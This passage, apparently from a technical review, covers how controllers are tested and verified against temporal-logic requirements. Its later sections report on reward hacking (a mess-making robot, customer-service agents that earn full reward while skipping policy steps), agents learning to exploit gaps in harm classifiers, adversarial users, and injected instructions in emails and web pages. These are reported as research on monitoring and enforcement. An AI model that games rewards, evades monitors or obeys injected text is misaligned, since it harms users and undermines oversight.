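The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and driving on a highway, at a merge and through a roundabout. In the pole-balancing task, the accurate simulator was counted as needing about 21 times as much computation as the least demanding one, so a test on it was worthwhile only if it was expected to give at least 21 times as much information.

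A simulator that needs less computation can produce failures that do not occur in the accurate one, so Shahrooei and colleagues checked these counterexamples and counted only the genuine ones. They tried versions with two and with three simulators. The better version used 26% to 70% less computation per genuine counterexample than ordinary Bayesian optimization on the accurate simulator, but in the merging task the other version saved less than 3%. For the same number of tests, using only the accurate simulator found more genuine counterexamples in four of the five tasks.

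The savings could be quite different on real simulators. Shahrooei and colleagues made their low-fidelity simulators by altering the accurate ones, sometimes in ways that changed the task. For example, the lowest-fidelity cart simulator pushed the cart with half the force. Their method also fits a single model to the whole score, so it loses the advantage of modeling each predicate separately.

Shi and colleagues reduce a different cost, the time it takes to run a neural network controller. In one of their self-driving tests, the network accounted for 79% of the running time. Their tool, Synthify, replaces it during the search with a simple formula that imitates it. For that car, the steering command is approximately

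0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272,

where η is the car's angle to the road and d is its distance from the centre line. When the search finds a violation, Synthify repeats the run with the real controller. If the violation disappears, the tool adjusts the formula to imitate the controller better at that setting.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, on eight control systems. In 50 attempts per system, Synthify found a violation every time, while PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5% of attempts. They had excluded seven other systems whose controllers had never violated their specifications in earlier work, so Synthify's 100% success rate applies only to controllers already known to fail. The formula can also miss a failure that depends on network behavior it doesn't reproduce.

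On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify was 12.8 times as fast on average, taking 2.6 seconds per violation compared with the other tool's 33.2. Most of that difference came from a platoon of four cars, where Synthify was 129 times as fast. On the other four systems, it was about three times as fast on average.

### Finding different failures

When a specification joins several requirements with "and", a search tends to keep finding violations of whichever requirement is easiest to break. The self-driving car had to keep its angle within 90 degrees in either direction and stay within 2 m of the centre line on either side, which makes four limits. In 50 attempts, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only the two angle limits.

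Synthify instead tries to violate one requirement at a time. It picks the requirement at random 90% of the time, and otherwise picks the one with the lowest score so far. Averaged over the eight systems, it found violations of 84% of the individual requirements, compared with 35% for PSY-TaLiRo. The share of requirements violated is a better measure than the number of counterexamples, though two violations of the same requirement can still have different causes.

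### Making sure the rule applies

A controller can satisfy an if-then rule without being tested on it when the rule's condition never occurs. For example, a quadcopter's battery may never run low during the test, or a ship required to give way when it meets another vessel may never meet one.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by scoring the "if" part and the "then" part of the rule separately. The search first looks for scenarios that contain an encounter, then for encounters in which the controlled ship breaks the rule. It adds a very large number to the score of every scenario without an encounter, so that any scenario with one ranks as more promising. The other ship must also obey the traffic rules, because otherwise a violation might be its fault.

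Müller and colleagues then use the counterexamples for training. In each training round, they search for scenarios in which the current controller breaks the rules and add them to a fixed-size pool, where the newest replace the oldest. The controller trains on scenarios drawn at random from this pool. The search has to continue throughout training because a scenario in which an earlier controller broke the rules may no longer be difficult for the current one. This training made the controller follow the rules more consistently in simulations with two ships on the open sea.

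### The falsification competition

Developers have compared their falsification tools in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), published in July, gives the latest results. Each tool tries 10 times to falsify each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the organisers rerun the submitted counterexamples where their checking software supports the model.

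Eight tools took part in 2026. One model, a car with an automatic gearbox, shows how much their results depend on the requirement. The tools control its throttle and brake, and the table gives the number of successful attempts out of 10, with the average number of simulations per success in brackets:

| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
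| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

ConBO-LS, which uses Bayesian optimization, looks weak in the first and last rows partly because it had to divide its 1,500 simulations among the gearbox model's ten requirements. Part-X, a method from the same team, splits the parameter space into regions and fits Gaussian processes within them. With a budget of 2,000 simulations, it found a violation of the first requirement in all 10 attempts, after about 31 simulations on average, so Gaussian processes are still competitive on this problem.

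CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to operate the car's pedals so that the car violates a requirement. It rewards the agent at each step according to how much the car's current behaviour contributes to a violation. In every attempt on each of the ten gearbox requirements, it found a violation within the 100 simulations its developers allowed.

GLLMPro, new in 2026, uses the large language model GPT-5 to propose new test inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and the scores so far. For each of the first two requirements, GLLMPro found a violation on its first simulation in every run, but for the gear-shift requirement it needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing.

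Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. No tool was best overall, and some entrants tuned their tools for each requirement or attempted only some of them.

### Guessing the failure from the names of the inputs

In the first row of the table, random testing ran 15,000 simulations over 10 attempts and found no violation. A driver would probably find one immediately by using full throttle and no brake. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows how narrow the range of violating inputs is. In its version of the test, full throttle throughout brings the car to 120.2 after 20 seconds, for a score of −0.2. If the driver eases off after the third of seven evenly spaced throttle settings, the car reaches only 119.6 in that time and passes.

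A search can fail even with hints about which inputs to favour. ATheNA, another 2026 entrant, lets engineers add such hints, and its developers set it to favour high throttle and low braking. It still failed in all 10 attempts, probably because its search rarely reached such an extreme combination. A language model can directly propose the maximum throttle at every step.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and tested it with GPT-5 mini. Besides the formula and the names of the inputs, its prompt includes the system's output over time and the moment that determined the score. For the run that reached 119.6, the prompt would show that the score of about 0.4 came from the speed at 20 seconds. In tests with a smaller model, each addition to the prompt generally improved the results.

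Compared with the best tools from the 2025 competition on 21 requirements, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14, including ties, and broke six of them on the first simulation in every run. A purely numerical search would have no information to guide that first simulation. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per run, while the other tools could use 1,500.

It found no counterexample for four requirements. For another, on a neural network that positions a magnet, it found one in 1 run out of 10, while random testing found one in all 10 runs, after an average of 39 simulations. The names of the inputs seem to help most when an obvious extreme causes the failure, and less when the failure depends on precise timing. The competition publishes its models and results, so a language model may have seen some of them in training.

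Whether a search finds a violation can depend heavily on the method. One requirement is that the pressure in a steam condenser must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. None of the 2026 entrants found a violation. But in 2025 a tool called FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, found one in all 10 attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK learns a simpler model of the system and calculates which states that model can reach.

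Results were also mixed for a simulated F-16 that must not hit the ground. Part-X found no crashes and estimated that 0% of the parameter space leads to one, while other tools reported a crash in every attempt.

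## What does a passed test prove?

A search can miss failures, as Part-X did on the simulated F-16. Ghosh and colleagues note that random testing gives no guarantee when it finds no failure. To conclude anything about untested settings, a tester needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. A single counterexample shows that a controller is unsafe in the simulator, and anyone can confirm it by rerunning the same setting.

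### The 2018 theorem

Ghosh and colleagues make this connection through the kernels of their predicate models. According to their theorem, if the combined lower bound that guides their search is above zero over the permitted set, then with probability at least 1 − δ the controller satisfies the specification for every permitted w, including unsimulated settings.

The proof starts from a band around each predicate's estimated value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true values stay inside their bands at every setting and in every round. When they do, the combined lower bound cannot exceed the true score, so if the bound is positive everywhere, the true score is too.

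Each band extends √β standard deviations above and below the estimate. For q predicates,

√β = B₁ + … + B_q + 4s √(1 + ln(1/δ) + I),

where s is the size of the measurement noise and I measures how much the tests so far have revealed about the predicates. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each predicate μᵢ has a complexity of at most Bᵢ, as measured by the kernel.
- Large measurement errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of known spread.
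- The tester calculates the width √β from these figures instead of choosing a convenient number.

The noise assumption is the easiest to meet. If w determines the whole run, the simulator returns exact values, so s is zero and only the sum of the B's remains. The theorem's δ accounts for unlucky noise but not for the chance that the tester chose the wrong kernel or set a B too low.

### How much one test can verify

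The complexity measure is a norm, a kind of length for functions. A function can be pictured as a sum of bumps, each with the shape of the kernel and its own weight. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3 if the kernel's highest value is 1. A function that rises and falls sharply over short distances needs large positive and negative weights, which give it a large norm.

Suppose a quadcopter scores 0.8 in a wind of 4 metres per second, in a simulator without noise. Let the kernel between winds d metres per second apart be k = 0.9^(d²). The lower bound on the score is then

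0.8k − B√(1 − k²).

With B = 2, the bound is positive for every wind within 0.84 metres per second of the tested one, but with B = 10, the same simulation verifies only winds within 0.17 metres per second. We can't tell from the result which value of B is right, because a score of 0.8 proves only that the norm is at least 0.8.

### Where does the complexity bound come from?

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when the width is wrong. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only settings whose lower bound is above a safety threshold. Its safety depends on the same kind of band as the 2018 theorem. They ran it 10,000 times on one artificial function with a norm of 10:

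| How they set the width | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2, a common choice | 2,862 |
| Calculated with δ = 0.01 and an assumed norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Calculated with δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10 | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, no more than about 100 runs should have been unsafe. The theory worked when the norm was right and failed badly when it was too low. These failure rates come from a single function and a different task, so we can't use them to estimate how often the 2018 method would wrongly verify a controller. But they show that a fixed width of 2 cannot replace the calculated one. Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used such a shortcut.

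They also could not find a practical way to calculate the norm. Mathematicians can describe it in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that is higher for functions with rapid oscillations, but an engineer can't turn knowledge of a quadcopter into a figure for B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats this conclusion for control engineers. Choosing a very large B is safe but makes the bands so wide that a tester may never verify anything.

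Later work tries to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting tuning algorithm is safe with high probability. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler object that this approach treats the unknown function as random, whereas an engineer usually faces one fixed function. They instead fit smooth curves through more and more points and extrapolate how the curves' norms grow.

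In 16 cases where the true norm was known, the estimates were very accurate. The upper bound was too low in one reported result, 4.49873 against a true value of 4.49880, although the paper says this never happened. The error is tiny, but it shows that the "upper bound" is still an estimate. The method also needs exact measurements on a dense grid, with up to 6,561 points for two parameters. A simulator can provide exact measurements, but a tester who can measure that many points has already covered most of the space.

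The problem remains open in practice. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a known bound on the norm, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that common shortcuts often invalidate the guarantees.

### Kinks and jumps

For some predicates, no finite B is correct. Wenzel and colleagues calculated the norms of simple functions between −1 and 1 under three kernels:

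| Function | Roughest kernel | Middle kernel | Smoothest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1.59 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| sin 2πx | 4.50 | 21.19 | 64.69 |
| Absolute value of x | 1.53 | Infinite | Infinite |

The absolute value has a kink at zero, which the two smoother kernels cannot fit. The braking car's predicate is a minimum over time, so it can also have a kink wherever the moment of closest approach changes. Fitting a separate model to each predicate does not help when the minimum is inside a single predicate.

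If a tester wrote the car's requirement as 100 predicates, one per time step, each with B = 1, the theorem would require a width of at least 100 because it sums their complexity bounds. A more careful proof could give each predicate its own width, since the models are separate. Another option is a rougher kernel, which permits kinks, but each test would then verify a smaller region around it.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler assumption for SafeOpt, a limit L on how fast the score can change. If a measured score y is wrong by at most E, the score at a distance d is at least

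y − E − Ld.

The same inequality could verify a controller. If the quadcopter's score changes by at most 0.2 for each metre per second of wind, an exact score of 0.8 verifies the controller for every wind less than 4 metres per second from the tested one. An engineer can sometimes derive L from physics, and the result then holds with certainty. It holds even where the score has kinks, because the minimum or maximum of several functions never changes faster than the fastest of them. If the tester instead estimates L from simulations, it has the same weakness as B, because the score may change faster between the tested settings.

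Both assumptions fail when a trajectory jumps. If a drone passes a branch with 1 mm to spare, a slightly stronger wind may make it clip the branch and tumble. *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (Johnson, Burden and Koditschek, 2015) uses instantaneous changes to approximate the fast but continuous motion of a robot making and breaking contact.

Jumps can occur without contact too. The valley car's score includes the time it takes to reach the goal. If the car barely gets there on one swing, slightly less power would make it roll back and need another, so the arrival time jumps. This predicate therefore does not satisfy the theorem's assumption either.

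### Too many settings to cover

Even with a correct B, verification takes many tests when there are many parameters. The braking car has 100 sensor readings, and testing every combination of just their lowest and highest values would take about 10³⁰ simulations. Ghosh and colleagues say that 250 random samples cannot cover this space evenly, and 250 samples chosen by a search can't either.

They also prove that after enough tests, the lowest score found is probably within ε of the true minimum. If that score is above ε, the controller passes. The required number of tests n satisfies

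n / (βγ) = C/ε²,

where C is a constant that depends on the noise and γ is the most information that n tests could provide. Halving ε requires at least four times as many tests. Ghosh and colleagues rely on γ growing more slowly than n. But with noisy measurements, β grows along with γ, so γ actually has to grow more slowly than √n. For some common kernels it doesn't when there are many parameters, and the proof then gives no finite number of tests.

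The 2018 experiments reported only counterexamples, so they did not test how well the method verifies a safe controller.

### Counting clean runs

A tester can instead ask how often the controller fails. If it fails on a random run with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%, so 300 passes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit on the failure rate after n passes is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

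This calculation needs no kernel and works for discontinuous scores. The number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 300 are enough for the braking car despite its 100 readings. But it supports only a chance constraint, since a controller that fails on one run in 200 will often pass. The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the test settings. If the tester draws winds evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second, the result does not apply to a coast where most winds are near 10.

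Runs chosen by a search are not a random sample. A search that settles near one setting may run 290 of its 300 tests there, which reveals little about the rest of the space. A sensible procedure is to use the search to find failures, repair them, and then test the finished controller on new random settings.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose a designer tests 20 controllers on 300 new runs each, and every controller has a 1% chance of failing on any run. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the designer reports only the result of a controller that passed, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

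### Using the scores as well

Counting failures treats a run that scores 0.01 the same as one that scores 2. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses the scores themselves. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how to apply it to trajectories and STL formulas.

Suppose a tester scores 99 independent runs and will make one more under the same conditions. Before the tester sees any results, the new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it scores below the fifth-lowest of the first 99 is at most 5%. If that fifth-lowest score is 0.1, the tester can predict with 95% probability that the next run will score at least 0.1. This method works for any distribution of scores.

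In general, a prediction with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The 99% prediction needs fewer runs than the roughly 300 in the earlier calculation because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have drawn. A controller with a 1% failure rate passes 99 runs in a row about 37% of the time, so a particular clean set is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. To reduce that 37% to 5%, the tester again needs 299 runs.

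### A conformal filter for an F-16

Beirami and Islam used conformal prediction during flight, in the filter that corrects the throttle commands of their simulated F-16. A simple equation predicts the next airspeed from the current airspeed, engine power and throttle. They measured the equation's errors on separate flights and set δ = 0.30, which gives a range meant to contain the next airspeed 70% of the time. The filter extends this range six steps, or 0.6 seconds, ahead and searches for a throttle setting that satisfies the STL formula even at the worst speed in the range.

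They compared it with the unfiltered controller and with a filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change. Each figure is the share of 20 flights that met the requirement:

| Conditions | Largest speed error allowed | No filter | Rate limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% in the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild disturbance | 4% in the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
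| Moderate disturbance | 3% in the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong disturbance | 2% in the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The conformal filter probably helps under strong disturbance. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 60% and 95% would occur only about 2% of the time. Its advantage over the rate limit is much less certain, because two equally good filters would differ by as much as these two did about 18% of the time. The conformal filter succeeded in 19 of 20 flights, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99.9%.

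The theory doesn't support calling this a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions, as Beirami and Islam do. The 70% applies to predictions one step ahead, while a flight has 600 steps. They also measured the errors in nominal flights, whereas the hardest test changed the aerodynamics and added noise and delays. Lindemann and colleagues also point out that when a controller's commands depend on the predicted range, the resulting flights no longer resemble the ones used to calculate that range. The 95% success rate is therefore an experimental result that does not follow from the choice of δ.

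### From the simulator to the world

A guarantee about simulated runs applies to a real machine only as far as the simulator is accurate. The simulator in the F-16 study updates only airspeed and engine power and keeps everything else at its value for straight, level flight, so no number of passing runs could rule out a spin.

Ghosh and colleagues reduce this problem by varying the simulator's parameters, w, around their estimated values, because the real values may differ. This works if the real machine behaves like the simulator for some permitted value of w. But if the simulator leaves out the way air swirls beneath a quadcopter near the ground, no value of w will reproduce that effect.

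Lindemann and colleagues accept that "reality will always be different from these simulators", and they describe a version of conformal prediction that allows for a limited difference. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between simulation and reality. A controller that fails on 1% of simulated runs could then fail on up to 6% of real ones. The 5-point limit has to come from the real machine, because the simulator can't supply it. If the difference may be large, the method's bound can become infinite and therefore useless.

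In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) add enough uncertainty to a simple model for its possible outputs to include everything they recorded from two robots during contact tasks. A proof that all the model's outputs are safe then also covers the recorded behaviour. But the next measurement may fall outside the model's range, and one such measurement would show that the model is wrong.

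Tests on the real machine avoid the simulator. If a quadcopter completes 300 flights without a failure, under independently drawn conditions that match its intended use, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Such tests are slow, and a failure may destroy the aircraft. If the designer changes the controller, the count has to start again.

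## What if the constraint is wrong, or the danger cannot be measured?

A controller can pass 300 test flights and still behave badly if its designers tested it against the wrong formula. A hard constraint stops good performance elsewhere from making up for a violation, but it can't correct for a requirement that the designer forgot or stated badly. For example, a quadcopter that never takes off satisfies the altitude rule and gets the best possible score, max(b − 0.3, 3 − 0) = 3 at every step, because leaving the ground only reduces the margin below 3 m.

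### Satisfying a rule that never applied

Logicians call this empty compliance vacuous satisfaction. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking computer chips, gives the standard example that "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is true of a system in which nobody sends a request. According to a common definition in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula does not change the verdict.

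For the altitude rule, "always (b < 0.3 → h < 3)", it is enough to try the strictest replacement for each part:

- Replacing "h < 3" with "false" turns the rule into "the battery is never low". If a flight satisfies this, the altitude limit never came into force.
- Replacing "b < 0.3" with "true" turns the rule into "always below 3 m". If a flight satisfies this, it would have complied at any charge, so the battery condition made no difference.

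A quadcopter that sits on its pad with a full battery satisfies both stricter rules. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses a check like the first one to find recorded signals that do not test the rule.

These checks reveal the gap, and designers usually close it by adding a requirement to finish the job, such as "get within 1 m of the customer in ten minutes". If the customer is 500 m away, staying on the pad now scores min(3, 1 − 500) = −499. The new requirement may conflict with the old one, for instance if the customer is on a fourth-floor balcony and the battery is low. The designer then has to relax or rank them.

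Software can find some conflicts between requirements in advance by checking whether any signal could satisfy them all. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes doing this efficiently as an important open problem. Requirements can pass this check and still be impossible for a real aircraft to meet, because it may be unable to produce any signal that satisfies them.

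### Earning the reward without doing the job

Reward functions have similar gaps. In reward hacking, a policy earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. Li and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical office robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, and so learns to make messes first. They propose temporal logic as a remedy. A formula such as "clean up every mess within ten minutes" removes the incentive to make messes, because cleaning up a hundred satisfies it no better than cleaning up one. But an idle robot in a clean office also satisfies it. If the designer adds "eventually clean up a mess" to rule out idleness, a robot in a spotless office can comply only by making a mess.

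Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, found that customer-service agents built on large language models can earn full reward without behaving as intended. τ²-bench, a set of simulated conversations, gives an agent full reward if the company's database is correct at the end. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded conversations against 37 rules from the companies' written policies. In the telecom tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its full-reward conversations. Claude 3.7 broke a rule in 97–99% of its full-reward conversations, but it was a minor rule that prohibits writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn.

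This is reward hacking only in a broad sense. Xiao and colleagues graded models that were already trained, so the results do not show that training on this reward taught the models to skip steps. But training on it would not discourage skipping steps.

A loophole in a reward is usually more dangerous than one in a formula. Training pushes a policy towards a reward loophole whenever the loophole yields more reward than the intended behaviour. A formula treats all compliant trajectories as equal, so it permits a loophole without favouring it. Training can still favour the loophole if the designer uses the robustness score, which for the altitude rule is highest on the ground, or adds a badly chosen reward. For example, if each delivery earns a reward of 1 but its energy use adds a penalty of 2, the best policy under the altitude rule is never to take off.

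### Can people see what a formula allows?

Someone has to inspect the requirement to find such loopholes, and in some respects this is easier with a formula than with a reward. A reader can examine each clause separately, and when a run fails, software can identify which clause was violated and when. A stated limit is also easier to check and contest than a penalty weight, as Ramirez and colleagues argue.

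But approving a formula means judging every trajectory it permits, and people are bad at this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 STL formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid, deciding for each formula whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

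The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33% on average. But half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan. In a safety check, wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous mistake, because it means approving a rule that permits failure.

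Participants preferred an English version of the formula to the symbols or a decision tree, but their judgments were not significantly more accurate with it. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone but the paper's own authors.

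In a follow-up with 55 adults, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Participants had to decide whether every trajectory that satisfied a formula would reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to an opponent. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw either three winning trajectories or one losing trajectory that satisfied the formula:

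| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with software checking each trajectory | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy. The accuracy figures exclude eight people who gave up. In the group without feedback, 34% of the drawn trajectories did not even satisfy the formula.

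Breaking a long formula into a hierarchy of shorter ones may help. In a study of 20 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) found accuracies of 65.0% for ordinary formulas and 86.3% for hierarchical ones. The study excluded respondents with low accuracy, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical group.

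None of these experiments asked people to predict behaviour from a reward function, so formulas could still be easier to check than rewards. People also seem to be more accurate when judging a single trajectory. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. However, participants in the earlier study had more training and only two answers to choose from.

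It therefore makes sense to have software generate unusual trajectories that satisfy the formula and show them to the designer, who judges whether each one is acceptable. Hurley and colleagues suggest using trajectories that only just satisfy it. For the altitude rule, the designer should also see the highest-scoring trajectory, in which the quadcopter never leaves the ground.

### From plain language to a formula

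Many people who know what a machine should do cannot write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate for them. The translation has to specify details that people often leave out when they speak. "Land when the battery is low" could become "always (b < 0.3 → eventually landed)", but that formula sets no deadline for landing. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which translates into STL, uses an explicit time window for every temporal operator, so a missing deadline appears as a window from zero to infinity.

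The translator also has to connect phrases such as "the battery is low" to predicates that the machine can evaluate. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing translators either assume someone has already done this or do it with low accuracy. Its method chooses a predicate from the system's list and then fills in the arguments. *ReasonSTL* (2026) adds that most work covers true-or-false statements and avoids physical units and numerical thresholds, which a rule like "b < 0.3 → h < 3" needs.

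Restricting the translator's choices can simplify translation. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (November 2026), Schön, Banse and colleagues divided translation into questions with fixed answer choices. A classifier answers them, so a robot with limited computing power does not need a general-purpose text generator. The method also worked for predicates and temporal patterns that were new to it.

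In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a plain-language policy into rules for a retail customer-service agent. With these rules enforced, a small open model completed 42% of its tasks and always followed the policy, the same results as with handwritten rules.

Equal results on one set of tasks do not prove that the two sets of rules are equivalent, and experts can make mistakes too. The retailer's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' translation of it, which they present as faithful, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It would permit a refund to someone else's gift card unless the refund tool or another rule prevented it.

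Human review is therefore still necessary. Xiao and colleagues have a language model translate each formula back into plain language for a person to check. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends checking the formula against a timeline drawn by separate software, because the translating model's explanation may not be enough for a non-expert. A timeline also has the advantage of coming from the formula itself, whereas the model's explanation may repeat the misunderstanding that produced a wrong formula.

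### When a classifier supplies the predicate

Instruments can measure height or battery charge, but not harm or deception. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude from it, and neither appears in a machine's recorded state.

A designer can train a classifier to give each action a harm score c between 0 and 1, and use 0.5 − c as the predicate. "Always 0.5 − c > 0" is then an ordinary formula, and the minimum and maximum rules apply to it. But a proof that the system satisfies this formula shows only that it never takes an action the classifier scores at 0.5 or above.

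A safety margin can cover an altimeter's error if that error has a known bound, just as it can cover a gust of wind. A classifier's error usually has no known bound. The classifier may give a seriously harmful action a harm score of only 0.02, and a margin large enough to catch that action would also block many harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. For a million actions, the results are:

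| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Ten harmful actions get through, and 91% of the blocked actions are harmless. Requiring the constraint to hold "always" makes false alarms worse because a single one fails the whole run. If errors are independent, a run of 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces false alarms but allows more harm, so the designer again has to trade safety against usefulness.

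The 1% miss rate also applies only to actions like those in the classifier's test data. An attacker who finds one harmful action that the classifier misses can repeat it. An agent trained against the classifier can learn to do the same, because it gets more reward by finding actions that the classifier wrongly accepts. This is reward hacking against the classifier, even though the formula is a hard constraint.

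### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through software tools, for example to open a customer's order or issue a refund. Each tool call leaves a record, so the list of calls can serve as the trajectory. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system that checks every call before it runs. One of its rules lets an agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email and the database shows the order belongs to that customer. If a proposed call breaks a rule, the model has to generate another.

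They tested Agent-C on 115 ordinary retail tasks and 17 in which the user tried to get the agent to break the policy. One comparison used DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether each call follows the written policy:

| Agent | Followed the policy (ordinary tasks) | Completed the task within the policy | Did the harmful task (adversarial tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unrestricted | 93% | 77% | 29% |
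| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, unrestricted | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% |

The 100% figures are expected from a system that blocks every call that breaks its rules. The completion rates are more informative, because a system can prevent violations by blocking useful work. Agent-C increased completion for both models, but obeying the rules did not ensure success. On a separate set of airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C followed the policy every time but completed only 44%.

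Xiao and colleagues obtained similar results with ContrAgent, which turns each temporal rule into a small state machine and updates it after every call. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks, some of which the company's procedures prohibited:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
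| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the success rate for blocking prohibited tasks fell to 45% when the rules were only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

A set of rules can miss unsafe runs even when every check is exact. In a separate analysis of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, ContrAgent detected 75.1%. Removing every error from its most influential predicate would have raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules' coverage.

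Some harms also don't show up in the tool calls. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which emails or web pages contained hidden instructions for the agent. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed the agent's reply. On another benchmark of 571 agent records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones. The ones it missed were harmful because of their meaning rather than a broken procedure.

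### Exact rules and matters of judgement

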